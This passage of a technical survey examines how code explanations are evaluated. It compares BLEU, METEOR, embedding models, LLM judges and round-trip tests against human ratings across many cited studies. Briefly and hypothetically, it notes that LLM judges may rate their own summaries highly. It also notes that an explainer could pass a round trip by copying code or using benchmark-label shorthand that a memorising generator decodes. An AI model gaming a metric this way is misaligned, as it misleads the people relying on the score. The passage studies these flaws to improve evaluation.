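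The clearest case of a reversed ranking comes from Sun and colleagues (2024). They gave four models the same prompt with four example summaries, and volunteers rated the results for 50 functions in each language. In Java, the ratings were 4.17 for GPT-4, 4.00 for GPT-3.5, 3.93 for CodeLlama and 3.18 for StarChat-β. In the same model order, the BLEU scores were 9.46, 12.49, 13.00 and 18.95, which exactly reverses the ranking. The ranking is also completely reversed in Python and C. METEOR's rank correlation with the ratings, calculated from the published averages, is −0.8 in Java, 0.2 in Python and 0.8 in C.

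With four models, a complete reversal of the ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of happening at random, and the three languages are not independent tests because they use the same models. None of the four was trained specifically on these references, so the result shows that differences in style can reverse a ranking even among models that all work from a prompt.

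## Do BLEU and METEOR agree with human readers?

In Sun and colleagues' study, volunteers' ratings put four models in exactly the opposite order to BLEU, but the volunteers rated only 50 functions in each language. Other researchers have collected thousands of human ratings to test text metrics, and some of their results favor BLEU and METEOR. In most of these studies, programmers rate a set of explanations, the researchers score the same explanations with each metric, and a correlation coefficient measures how closely the ratings and scores agree.

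### The case for text metrics

Text metrics take very little compute and always give the same explanation the same score, but human raters are less consistent. In *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022) had 30 professional Java programmers rate summaries on a four-point scale. Two programmers gave the same summary the same rating only about 45% of the time. Researchers therefore usually compare metrics with the average of several ratings.

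The most favorable study of longer explanations is *CodeExp* (2022) by Cui, Wang and colleagues, who trained several models to write multi-line docstrings describing a function's inputs, outputs and branches. Ten annotators, all with more than two years of Python experience, then rated docstrings for 180 functions. Each function had nine docstrings, eight from models and one from the original programmer, and the annotators did not know which was which. They scored each docstring from 0 to 4 on four questions.

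The table shows Kendall's coefficient between each metric and the annotators. The last column gives the best result among the other five metrics.

| What the annotators rated | BLEU | METEOR | Best other metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy: does it convey what the code does? | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Coverage: does it include the important details? | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Coherence: is it correct and related to the code? | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
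| Fluency: is it grammatical and easy to read? | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Average of the four | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

BLEU and METEOR did better overall than ROUGE, BERTScore and a version of BERTScore adapted to code. They also beat a new metric that checks whether a docstring contains the words shared by the code and the reference, although that metric scored highest on coverage. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend BLEU and METEOR for code explanations.

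A coefficient of 0.36 is better than chance but leaves many errors. The version of Kendall's coefficient in this study ignores pairs that the annotators rated equally. If a metric never ties, 0.36 means that it puts about 68% of the remaining pairs in the annotators' order, compared with 50% by chance. Both metrics' scores match human ratings most closely on fluency and least closely on correctness. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics don't verify meaning well enough and hope for other metrics that check facts.

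The study's published averages also allow a comparison of how human ratings and metric scores rank six models. The human ratings come from the 180 functions, and the metric scores come from the study's automatic evaluation.

| Model and its training docstrings | Human rating | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, filtered set | 3.45 | 8.02 | 24.38 |
| CodeT5, full set, then filtered | 3.38 | 9.91 | 26.87 |
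| GPT-Neo 2.7B, full set, then filtered | 3.32 | 10.72 | 26.87 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, full set, then filtered | 3.31 | 10.45 | 26.31 |
| GPT-2, full set, then filtered | 3.20 | 5.19 | 20.30 |
| CodeT5, full set | 2.61 | 5.39 | 17.51 |

The rank correlation with the human ratings, calculated from these figures, is 0.43 for BLEU and 0.64 for METEOR. Both metrics separate the four better models from the two worse ones. Both also rank the annotators' favorite model fourth, though the human ratings of the top four differ by only 0.14.

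All six models learned from the same collection of GitHub docstrings, so their styles should be similar. Under the formula in the previous section, text metrics rank models most reliably when styles are similar. The annotators also gave an average of 3.32 to docstrings from Codex, a general code model without this training, level with the larger GPT-Neo. Cui and colleagues published no BLEU or METEOR scores for Codex, so their results can't show whether the metrics would have scored it fairly.

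### How large must a difference be?

Researchers mostly use text metrics to decide whether a new model beats an old one, and the margin is often a point or two. *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks* (Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova, 2021) tested whether readers would notice such gains. Its 226 annotators, 48 of them professional developers, rated 2,298 summaries of Java methods, with three ratings per summary. The summaries came from five neural models and the original programmers.

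When two models' scores differed by less than 2 points, the difference did not reliably indicate which model readers would prefer. For differences of 2 to 5 points, METEOR and chrF, which counts shared runs of characters instead of words, became highly reliable, while corpus-level BLEU remained unreliable. In Shi and colleagues' comparison of BLEU variants, Rencos led NCS by about four points under corpus-level BLEU, so that lead alone is weak evidence that readers would prefer Rencos.

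These thresholds come from models that learned to imitate programmers' comments, and they may not apply to models that write in different styles. In Sun and colleagues' study, StarChat-β scored 9.5 BLEU points higher than GPT-4 on Java, although volunteers preferred GPT-4. A large gap is therefore more reliable evidence than a small one only if the models write in similar styles.

Hu, Chen and colleagues, in *Correlating Automated and Human Evaluation of Code Documentation Generation Quality*, also found that METEOR agreed best with human ratings among the common metrics. Fifteen professional developers and nine graduate students rated generated comments for Java methods and generated commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. Six people rated each text on six qualities, including naturalness, content adequacy and usefulness. METEOR's Pearson correlation with the ratings,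 which measures how close two sets of scores come to a straight-line relationship, was about 0.7. Different annotators' ratings correlated with one another at about 0.8.

METEOR thus came fairly close to the agreement between people. But the automatic metrics still ranked the documentation differently from the annotators, and Hu and colleagues concluded that the metrics can't replace human evaluation. One of their examples is this Java method:

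```java
boolean goFromRetiredToDead() {
    return compareAndSet(Status.RETIRED, Status.DEAD);
}
```

The reference is "attempts to transition the entry from retired to dead when releasing the handle." A model's comment began "attempts to transition the entry from idle to customise" and went on to mention eviction from the idle cache. Six developers all thought it was minimally useful, since it gets both statuses wrong. By the formulas given earlier, it scores 0.36 on BLEU-4 and 0.65 on METEOR. The invented explanation "Tries to change the status from retired to dead" is correct but scores only 0.21 and 0.45. Despite its good average correlation, METEOR ranks the wrong comment higher on this function, just as BLEU does.

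### Similarity to the reference is only part of quality

The coefficients also depend on what the raters judge. In the study by Haque and colleagues, each programmer saw 210 Java methods. For each method, they first rated the accuracy, completeness and conciseness of one summary, either the original comment or one from a simple neural model. They then read the other summary and rated how similar the two were.

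The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the average ratings. SentenceBERT turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists. The last row treats the programmers' own similarity ratings as a metric.

| Measure | Similarity | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| METEOR | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
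| SentenceBERT | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Programmers' similarity ratings | – | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

BLEU and METEOR measure similarity well but accuracy much less well, and the last row helps explain why. A metric that perfectly reproduced the programmers' similarity ratings would have a correlation of only 0.55 with accuracy, and METEOR already reaches 0.47. Better matching of words or meanings can therefore add little if the metric still only compares the explanation with the reference.

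The references cause part of this loss. On average, the programmers rated the original comments as less accurate than the model's summaries, but more complete. For a method called `buildSpatialQueryString`, the model wrote "build a query from the given string", which mostly repeats the method's name. The original comment described a spatial query in the syntax of a particular plugin. The programmers rated the model's summary as more accurate but less complete. A single similarity score can't show accuracy and completeness separately.

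Haque and colleagues recommend adding SentenceBERT to BLEU, while Cui and colleagues recommend BLEU and METEOR, but their results hardly conflict. On Kendall's scale, BLEU correlates with accuracy at 0.32 in the Haque study, METEOR at 0.34, and SentenceBERT at 0.37. The BLEU and METEOR figures are almost the same as the 0.33 that both metrics reached on coherence in *CodeExp*, where Cui and colleagues did not test SentenceBERT.

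### The same metrics on several sets of ratings

Robinson and Kummerfeld brought together several of these sets of ratings and scored all the rated summaries with the same software. They included the overall scores from the Roy study, the similarity and accuracy ratings from the Haque study, and Gao and colleagues' ratings of 500 Java and 500 Python summaries. Gao's raters judged adequacy, meaning how much of the code's function the summary preserved.

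They also tested newer methods, including voyage-code-3, an embedding model that works like SentenceBERT but specializes in code. The last two rows of the table show results for a language model, Claude 3 Opus, as the judge with and without the reference. All values are rank correlations with the human ratings.

| Measure | Overall quality (Roy) | Similarity (Haque) | Accuracy (Haque) | Adequacy, Java (Gao) | Adequacy, Python (Gao) |
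|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| METEOR | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| SIDE | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| voyage-code-3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Claude, with reference | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Claude, without reference | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

METEOR's coefficient falls from 0.75 for similarity to 0.31 for overall quality. The two columns come from different summaries and raters, so not all of the drop reflects the difference between similarity and quality, but METEOR also drops from similarity to accuracy within the Haque study. Claude has the highest coefficients for overall quality, accuracy and adequacy, while the embedding model has the highest for similarity.

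BLEU scored 0.55 for similarity, lower than the 0.72 that Haque and colleagues obtained from the same ratings. METEOR scored 0.75 both times. The two groups computed BLEU with different software packages, which probably explains the gap.

Longer summaries also tended to get higher BLEU and METEOR scores. In the Haque data, the correlation with the number of characters in the summary was 0.43 for BLEU and 0.32 for METEOR, while the programmers' accuracy ratings were almost unrelated to length, at 0.06.

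Robinson and Kummerfeld grouped the Haque data by reference quality. With medium- or high-quality references, all the methods predicted adequacy about equally well. With poor references, the text metrics and embedding models did much worse, while the language-model judges, which also saw the code, did not. BLEU and METEOR are therefore easier to defend on a benchmark with carefully written docstrings than on comments collected from public repositories.

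### Ratings of summaries from large language models

Most of the summaries in these studies come from small neural models that predate ChatGPT. Robinson and Kummerfeld also used a set by Su and colleagues that includes summaries written by GPT-4 and Gemini. Ten people rated each of 240 pairs of summaries for informativeness, meaning whether the summary helped them understand why the method exists in its project.

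On this set, the rank correlation with human judgments was 0.07 for BLEU and −0.09 for METEOR, so neither metric was useful for predicting how readers ranked the explanations. SIDE had the highest correlation, at 0.45, and voyage-code-3 reached 0.34.

Robinson and Kummerfeld attribute the unusual results to the references, so the change of models may not be the cause. The raters judged how well a summary conveyed a method's purpose, and programmers had written the references specifically to explain that purpose. A model given only the method's code often could not have determined why the project needed it. Separating the two explanations would require accuracy ratings for summaries from both small models and large language models on the same methods.

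### Understanding instead of opinion

All these studies treat programmers' opinions as the standard, but a summary that programmers like may not help them. Stapleton and colleagues tested this in the comprehension study mentioned earlier, which had 45 participants, 35 of them undergraduates. Each participant received ten Java methods with summaries and answered three questions about each, such as what would happen if a certain value changed. Four graders marked the answers from 1 to 5.

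The average mark was 3.52 with human-written summaries and 3.40 with machine-generated ones. Among the machine-generated summaries, the rank correlation between a summary's score and the marks was 0.140 for BLEU and 0.151 for ROUGE. Both correlations are statistically significant but far too weak to predict which summaries help. The study did not include METEOR.

The participants' own ratings tracked their marks even less closely. After each method, they rated the summary's quality from 1 to 5, and these ratings had a correlation of −0.022 with their marks. A metric that agreed perfectly with these ratings would therefore not have predicted how well the participants understood the code.

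However, the design makes a strong correlation unlikely for any measure. The participants could read the code, so a poor summary did them little harm, and even switching from machine-generated to human-written summaries changed the average mark by only 0.12. A better test would give people only the summary and ask them what the function returns for certain inputs.

Stapleton and colleagues came close to that with a second task, which resembles a round trip with a person as the generator. Participants wrote a missing method for a Java class using its description and summaries of the other methods, and hidden tests checked their code. The task produced no significant results, but it did show that a summary can influence what people write. For one method, 75% of the participants with human-written summaries used the class's adjacency matrix (a table of the links in a network), compared with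 20% of those with machine-generated summaries, which did not mention the matrix.

Results also depend on the kind of participant. Farjana and colleagues describe a controlled study by Kruse and colleagues on documentation written by ChatGPT-like tools. Students rated the output of a fixed prompt with examples higher, while professionals valued the freedom to write their own prompts.

### Scores that use the code

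SIDE has the more uneven results of the scores that take the code into account. It beat METEOR on the Roy ratings of overall quality and informativeness, but did worse on accuracy and on both sets of adequacy ratings from Gao and colleagues. Its correlation on the Python summaries was only 0.10, probably because its developers trained it on Java alone.

The judge that Robinson and Kummerfeld tested is a model prompted to act as a professional software engineer. It receives the function, the generated summary and, in one version, the reference. It lists the steps it would take, carries them out, and then responds to the statement "Independent of other factors, I feel the new summary is accurate" with one of four answers from "Strongly agree" to "Strongly disagree".

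Its coefficient of 0.47 for overall quality was significantly higher than BLEU's, but the versions with and without the reference did not differ significantly.

The results depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In an early trial on the Java summaries, asking whether the summary was accurate gave a correlation of 0.59 with the adequacy ratings, while asking whether it was inaccurate gave 0.16. The judge's answers also did not isolate a single quality. When the researchers asked only about conciseness, the answers still correlated more with adequacy (0.59) than with conciseness (0.35). The researchers had developed the prompt with Claude, so GPT-4o and the smaller model OLMo 2 may have scored lower partly because the prompt suited Claude better.

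A judge may also favor its own writing. Claude gave the highest possible rating to 92.7% of a set of summaries it had written. No people rated those summaries, so some of the high ratings may have been deserved. GPT-4o, by contrast, ranked the systems that used GPT-4 last. Robinson and Kummerfeld still consider self-preference a risk. They advise using a judge together with an embedding model during development, and human raters for the final evaluation.

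A judge that misunderstands the code can make similar mistakes. A model that wrongly treated Python's `range(a, b)` as including b would approve the faulty explanation of `sum_range` that left out the word "not". If the same model also wrote the explanation, it would probably make the same error in both writing and judging.

Dristi and Dwyer tested two newer judges, and both matched people's choices far less often than SONAR's round-trip score did. But their study compared pairs of summaries of the same function, while Robinson and Kummerfeld measured correlation across many different functions, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

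Using an LLM as a judge is cheap compared with paying human raters. Robinson and Kummerfeld paid 2.4 cents per summary for Claude's judgments, so scoring ten models on 164 functions would cost about $39. The embedding model would score the same summaries for less than a cent.

### What new papers report

Most researchers still rely on text metrics. Six of ten papers from 2024 used only n-gram metrics, and Farjana and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed in 2026 depended on word overlap. Conclusions about how to prompt a model are therefore often based on BLEU scores. In a study by Khan and colleagues, for instance, adding one example summary to the prompt raised the best overall BLEU score from 12.81 to 20.63. As with the prompts that Phillips and colleagues tested, the gain could come from better imitation, better understanding or both.

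Niu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PassSum*, report BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L scores for a new summarization model, along with a human evaluation. On BLEU, PassSum beats its closest rival by 48.01 to 46.03 on Java and by 35.14 to 34.11 on Python. Both leads are under 2 points, and Roy and colleagues found BLEU differences that small unreliable. On METEOR, PassSum leads by 3.0 points on Java and 2.8 on Python, and METEOR agreed well with readers on differences of that size. All the models learned from the same comments, so the METEOR result is reasonable evidence that readers would prefer PassSum's summaries. Niu and colleagues also report that PassSum's lead is statistically significant, but that test only shows the difference in scores is unlikely to be due to chance.

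## What does round-trip evaluation get wrong?

Round-trip evaluation ignores wording, so it avoids most of the errors that make BLEU and METEOR unreliable. But it introduces other errors, some of which also mis-rank explainers.

### Explaining and coding share one score

When one model both explains and rebuilds the code, better coding raises its score even if its explanations stay the same.

Allamanis and colleagues compared each model's round-trip score on HumanEval with its ordinary pass@1, for which the model writes code from the human docstring. Across seven models, the Pearson correlation was 0.96, both on HumanEval and on ARCADE, a set of data-science questions for programming notebooks. Three of the seven models are versions of PaLM 2 with the same number of parameters, and their scores rose together too, so model size alone can't explain the correlation. Allamanis and colleagues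 took the result as evidence that the round trip is a valid test of coding models, which was their aim. But a score that follows coding ability this closely leaves little room for differences in explaining, which is a warning for anyone using it to rank explainers.

The table gives their HumanEval results, in percent, for models from 2023 and early 2024. The "no explanation" column is the round-trip score minus the lift. The last column is a rough calculation from the published figures.

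| Model | Code from docstrings | Round trip | No explanation | Lift | Lift as a share of the docstrings' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | 8.5 | −0.2 | −2% |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 15% |
| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6 | 18.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 34% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 15.2 | 3.7 | 20% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3 | 31.7 | 11.0 | 20.7 | 59% |
| Gemini v1 Pro | 63.4 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 19.6 | 41% |
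| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6 | 40.2 | 9.8 | 30.4 | 46% |

Only one of the 21 pairs of models changes order between the first two columns. Allamanis and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.90, but these figures give 0.96. Their 0.90 matches Kendall's coefficient.

Gemini Nano 2 scores 0.6 points higher than PaLM 2-S* on the round trip, which is well within the variation between runs. But PaLM 2-S*'s explanations helped more, with a lift of 9.8 points compared with 3.7 for Gemini Nano 2. Gemini Nano 2 solved 15.2% of the problems with no explanation, which accounts for four-fifths of its round-trip score, while PaLM 2-S* solved only 8.5% that way. Gemini v1 Pro and StarCoder2 also change places when ranked by lift, but their lifts differ by only 1.1 points, which could be chance.

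Lift corrects for what a generator can do without an explanation, but not for what it can't do even with a perfect one. The last column therefore divides the lift by the gain that human docstrings gave over no explanation. StarCoder2's explanations achieved 59% of that gain and DeepSeekCoder's 46%, so DeepSeekCoder drops to second place despite having the highest round-trip score and lift. The calculation is crude because the docstrings contain example calls that the explainers were not asked to write, and four of the docstring scores come from a public leaderboard instead of the same experiment. Still, StarCoder2 is plausibly the best explainer in the table, although its round-trip score ranks it third.

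HumanEvalExplain has no condition without an explanation, but Muennighoff and colleagues also had each model write code from the docstrings. The table gives pass@1 averaged over the six languages.

| Model | Code from docstrings | Round trip | Round trip as a share of the docstring score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.3 | 52.1 | 67% |
| WizardCoder | 40.1 | 27.5 | 69% |
| OctoCoder | 35.5 | 24.5 | 69% |
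| OctoGeeX | 30.9 | 22.9 | 74% |
| StarChat-β | 26.3 | 20.1 | 76% |
| BLOOMZ | 11.5 | 7.5 | 65% |
| InstructCodeT5+ | 17.1 | 3.5 | 20% |
| CodeGeeX2 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 0% |
| StarCoder | 27.6 | 0.0 | 0% |

The last three models have other problems, covered below. The remaining six rank in the same order on both scores, and each model's round-trip score is between 65% and 76% of its docstring score. Their code-writing ability alone would therefore have predicted how HumanEvalExplain ranks them as explainers.

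The obvious fix is to give every explainer the same generator, as Dristi and Dwyer do. Allamanis and colleagues avoided this to prevent mismatches between models, but SONAR's scores kept nearly the same order when Dristi and Dwyer replaced the generator. A shared generator can still push scores into a narrow range, because a strong one fills in what a vague explanation leaves out and a weak one fails on good explanations. In Dristi and Dwyer's study, most of the eleven summarizers had an average correctness between 0.75 and 1.00, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

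### Names that give the answer away

A wrong explanation like B can pass if the function's name is enough for the generator to write the correct code. In the "no explanation" column above, models given only the header solved between 7% and 15% of HumanEval problems. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so its solutions may appear many times in later models' training data, and their rate could be much higher.

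Names also help the explainer. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the class, method and variable names in Python code without changing what the code does, then asked four models to summarize both versions. The code came from ClassEval, whose classes have descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. GPT-4o rated each summary from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as whether it captured the code's intent, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0–100.

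| Summarizer | ClassEval, original names | ClassEval, replaced names | LiveCodeBench, original | LiveCodeBench, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

With the original names, the four models score within 1.5 points of one another on whole classes. After renaming, their scores span 18 points, and GPT-4o comes last even though it was also the judge. In a class that implements Minesweeper, GPT-4o recognized the game from names like `MinesweeperGame` and `sweep`, but after the renaming it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Scores on the contest code fell much less. Its variable names are typically about two characters long, compared with about eight in ClassEval, so they already gave the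 models few clues.

Le and colleagues also asked models to predict a program's output, which depends only on what the code does. In a preliminary test on ClassEval, pass@1 fell from 85.7 to 76.1 when the names changed, and on LiveCodeBench it fell from 85.4 to 71.2. They suspect that familiar names help models recall code they have seen before. A generator that reads a familiar header could benefit in the same way, though Le and colleagues did not test code generation from explanations.

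A researcher can reduce the leak by renaming the function and its parameters only for the generator. The explainer sees the original code, and the generator has to complete `f(a, b)`. This works for `has_close_elements` because one input is a list and the other a single number, so the generator can match "the threshold" to the right input. It works less well for a function with three whole-number inputs, where a good explanation may mention "the width" without showing which input that is. Lift is simpler to use because it keeps the original names and subtracts their effect.

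Memorized code is harder to remove, since a model may know the original function even if it is renamed. Muennighoff and colleagues wrote the versions of HumanEval in other languages by hand, partly because developers of many training sets already filter out the Python problems. They warn that this may not be true for GPT-4. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a round-trip benchmark that uses whole source files from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software projects that model developers commonly exclude from training data. The benchmark relies on that filtering. Testing a model without the description would show whether it can write the file from memory.

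### Copies and shorthand

An explainer can also pass by copying code into its explanation. In HumanEvalExplain, the generator still receives any fragments that the deletion rule misses. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) is stricter in a related task, where one model turns a mathematical expression into a word problem and another recovers the expression. It uses a set of rules to reject any word problem that contains mathematical notation, such as "A + B", and counts each rejection as a failed round trip, so including a formula can't improve the score.

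Because rejections count as failures, stricter rules could only lower the success rate. If the rules miss a hint, the second model has an easier job and the success rate is too high, so the measured loss from passing through ordinary language is a minimum. The same rules would be too harsh for code explanations, where a short formula can be the clearest wording. For example, "Returns n²" is a good explanation of `car_race_collision`.

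*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* leaves copying possible but makes it visible. Alongside the success of the rebuilt code, it reports a density:

density = tokens in the description / tokens in the code described

Density is the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) in a description divided by the number in the original code. A word-for-word copy has a density of 1, and a 24-token description of an 80-token function has a density of 0.3. Two explainers with equal success rates can therefore have different densities if one needed three times as much text. The benchmark also hides the original unit tests from the explainer and has a separate model write the new code.

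A separate generator also protects against descriptions that only the explainer itself can decode. SONAR's generator swap suggests that such descriptions are rare among ordinary summaries, but the models that wrote those summaries were not rewarded for suiting a particular generator.

Changing the generator would not rule out all shorthand. Suppose an explainer described `has_close_elements` as "HumanEval/0", its label in the dataset. The label has 11 characters, which is below both the 20-character threshold for deletion and the length limit. Any generator that had memorized the benchmark could write the function from the label, but a programmer would learn nothing from it. Lift and density would not reveal the problem, because lift would be high and density very low, as for an excellent explanation. A person, or a model told to judge readability, would notice it immediately.

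### Answers in the wrong form

StarCoder and CodeGeeX2 scored 0 because they answered in code, but when prompted to fill in a missing docstring, StarCoder averaged 16.6 across the six languages, which would lift it from last place to sixth of the nine models. In Rust, its score of 16.7 is ahead of OctoCoder's 14.8 and almost level with WizardCoder's 16.9, so the prompt alone moves it from last place to third.

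Training data had a similar effect. Muennighoff and colleagues trained StarCoder further on several sets of example instructions and answers, and tested each version in Python.

| Additional training data | Code from docstrings | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 0.0 |
| Self-Instruct (code as answers) | 43.0 | 0.6 |
| OASST (chat dialogues, mostly prose) | 46.4 | 34.5 |
| xP3x (many short answers) and OASST | 45.0 | 28.4 |
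| CommitPackFT (code changes) and OASST | 46.2 | 35.1 |

Self-Instruct improved the model's coding by more than nine points but left it almost unable to complete a round trip. Chat dialogues raised the round-trip score to 34.5. The dialogues taught the model to answer a request for an explanation with an explanation, but they are unlikely to have taught it much about reading code. The short answers in xP3x then lowered the score by six points, which Muennighoff and colleagues attribute to a habit of answering too briefly.

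Muennighoff and colleagues also found that all the models often exceeded the character limit, and suggest that human raters' preference for long answers may have shaped the models' training. Models also process text as tokens rather than single characters, which makes it hard for them to count characters exactly.

The generator can also make errors of form. In the docstring task, GPT-4 wrote a Go function that imported a math library it never used. Go does not compile programs with unused imports, so the function failed every test. In a round-trip evaluation, such a failure would count against the explanation.

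These scores are fair if the benchmark measures whether a model follows instructions, since a user who asks for 200 characters of prose and gets code or half a sentence has received a bad explanation. But a reader who wants to know whether the model understood the function needs these failures reported separately, for instance as the share of answers that contained no prose and the share that the limit cut short. Asking for a number of words or sentences instead of characters would probably prevent many of these failures.

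### Behavior the tests never check

The seven unit tests for `has_close_elements` expose B, but they miss a smaller error. Consider a fourth invented explanation:

> **D:** "Returns True when some pair of elements differs by no more than the threshold, otherwise False."

D is wrong when the smallest difference exactly equals the threshold. For the list [1.0, 2.0] and a threshold of 1.0, the real function returns False, but code that follows D returns True. None of the seven tests covers this case, so D passes all of them and scores the same as A.

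EvalPlus addresses this weakness by adding many more test inputs to the HumanEval problems. Allamanis and colleagues took some of their docstring scores from its leaderboard, but used those based on the original tests. SONAR's generated inputs might also expose D, for example with two equal numbers and a threshold of 0. But SONAR gives partial credit, which nearly hides errors in rare cases. If 3 of 1,000 inputs contained an exact tie, D would score 0.997, while unit tests that covered the case would fail it outright.

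Hardware designs allow a more complete check, because a circuit handles a fixed number of bits and software can in principle compare two circuits on every input. *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) includes round trips for such designs and requires the rebuilt circuit to be equivalent to the original. One design detects whether an 8-bit addition or subtraction has overflowed, meaning that its result does not fit. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a familiar textbook formula that fails on subtraction. The formula would have passed a test suite that contained only additions.

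Round-trip evaluation can reject a good description when its check is too strict. Allamanis and colleagues also ran round trips on code edits, where a model describes a change and then tries to make the same change from its description. They had no tests for these edits, so they counted a trip as successful only if the result matched the original exactly. An edit that did the same job with a different variable name would fail.

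When nothing can be run, the comparison depends on a model's judgment, and the round trip loses much of its advantage. *claimcheck* reports on Mathesis, a system for mathematical statements in the formal language Lean. On statements labeled by hand, a round trip had an F1 score of 0.65 and the rival method 0.85. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases found. The result suggests that much of the round trip's strength comes from the tests, but it comes from mathematics and a single model, DeepSeek-V3, so it may not carry over to code explanations.

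### Paraphrase without purpose

Even with perfect tests, the hardest problem would remain, because a model can generate correct code from an explanation that no reader would want. For example, one of OctoCoder's successful round trips involves `FruitDistribution`, a Go function that takes a phrase counting the apples and oranges in a basket, along with the total number of fruits, and calculates the number of mangoes. According to OctoCoder's explanation, the function splits the string at spaces and tries to convert each piece to a whole number with `strconv.Atoi`, and each number it finds "is subtracted from n". The explanation never mentions fruit, but it gets full marks because a generator can turn each sentence back into a line of code.

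The docstring's account of the basket would be more useful to a programmer who wanted to know why the function exists. But it adds nothing to a round-trip score if the explanation already specifies the behavior, and under a length limit it may lower the score by taking up space that a detail needs. The same is true of the reasons behind a design, such as a note that the slow method is acceptable because the lists are always short. Muennighoff and colleagues list this as a limitation, since executing code shows only whether it works and people judge more than that.

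Dristi and Dwyer try to measure what the correctness score misses. Their abstraction score rests on the idea that an explanation full of implementation details forces every generator to write nearly the same program, while one that describes only the behavior leaves them free. They compute it in three steps:

1. Three generators each write three programs from the summary, with instructions to keep any implementation detail it mentions and to choose freely otherwise.
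2. For each of the 36 pairs among the nine programs, SONAR computes two similarities. One compares the programs' tokens and the other compares graphs of their syntax, order of execution and flow of data. Each is the number of elements the two programs share divided by the number that occur in either. The pair's similarity is the average of the two.
3. The abstraction score is 1 minus the average similarity of all the pairs.

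If the nine programs have an average similarity of 0.6, the summary's abstraction is 0.4. Most of the language models Dristi and Dwyer tested scored between 0.25 and 0.50.

The table gives the rank correlation between abstraction and the results of the later tasks. The correlations in the second column control for SONAR's other three scores. An asterisk marks statistically significant correlations.

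| Outcome | Abstraction | Other scores held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the matching Java function | 0.18* | 0.20* |
| Variety among five Java translations | 0.28* | 0.25* |
| Speed of the optimized program | 0.11* | 0.10* |
| Working Java translation | −0.11* | −0.07 |
| Test writing | −0.21* | −0.15* |

Abstract summaries helped search models find the same function in another language, a task where the correctness score did not help. The correlation with variety is less informative, because it shows that summaries that lead to varied Python programs also lead to varied Java programs. Abstract summaries made test writing worse, probably because a test needs exact details. A test for `mostFrequentEven` has to include the rule that the smallest number wins a tie, and an abstract summary is more likely to omit it.

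Abstraction also isn't enough on its own. "This function processes a list of numbers" would lead to nine very different programs and therefore score very high on abstraction. CodeT5, the smallest summarizer in the study, wrote more abstract summaries than most of the language models, but they were less correct. A useful explanation needs to do well on both, and the two sometimes conflict. In *RTL-BenchLS*, one design computes a checksum by combining bits at positions 0, 5 and 12, so describing its behavior requires those low-level details. GPT-4o wrote only that "certain bits" are combined, and the rebuilt circuit failed. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 listed all three positions and succeeded.

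The conflict is milder in ordinary functions. When Dristi and Dwyer asked models for summaries that were correct, abstract, concise and fluent, or showed them two good examples, abstraction rose by as much as 10 points on a 100-point scale and correctness stayed about the same. Models can therefore do well on a round trip without narrating the code line by line, though the score doesn't penalize them for doing so.

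SONAR's two other scores, conciseness and fluency, address readability, but only conciseness uses regeneration. A model shortens the summary three times, and the conciseness score depends on the shortest version that still leads to the same program. If the shortest such version of a 40-word summary has 30 words, the score is 0.75. The comparison is with the program generated from the full summary, not with the original function, so a short, wrong explanation like B can get full marks. For fluency, Dristi and Dwyer measured how predictable the summary's wording is to GPT-2, an older language model. The later tasks can't show whether either score captures what human readers need, since models easily handle long or clumsy text.

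### Grading students' explanations

Teachers have run into the same problem. Many introductory programming courses use "Explain in Plain English" questions, which ask students for a high-level description of a piece of code. *ReDefining Code Comprehension* (2025) explains that teachers want to know whether a student can "see the forest for the trees", an ability associated with success in writing code. A line-by-line answer may be accurate, but it doesn't demonstrate that ability.

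*Code Generation Based Grading* (Smith and Zilles, 2023) tests a round trip as a replacement for slow manual grading. A language model writes code from a student's answer, and the answer is marked correct if the code passes test cases. On answers from past exams in a Python course, the method agreed moderately with human graders. They disagreed mainly over low-level, line-by-line descriptions, which the round trip accepted more readily. This is better evidence for the paraphrase problem than any benchmark of models, because the graders had a clear idea of what a good explanation was and judged real attempts at it.

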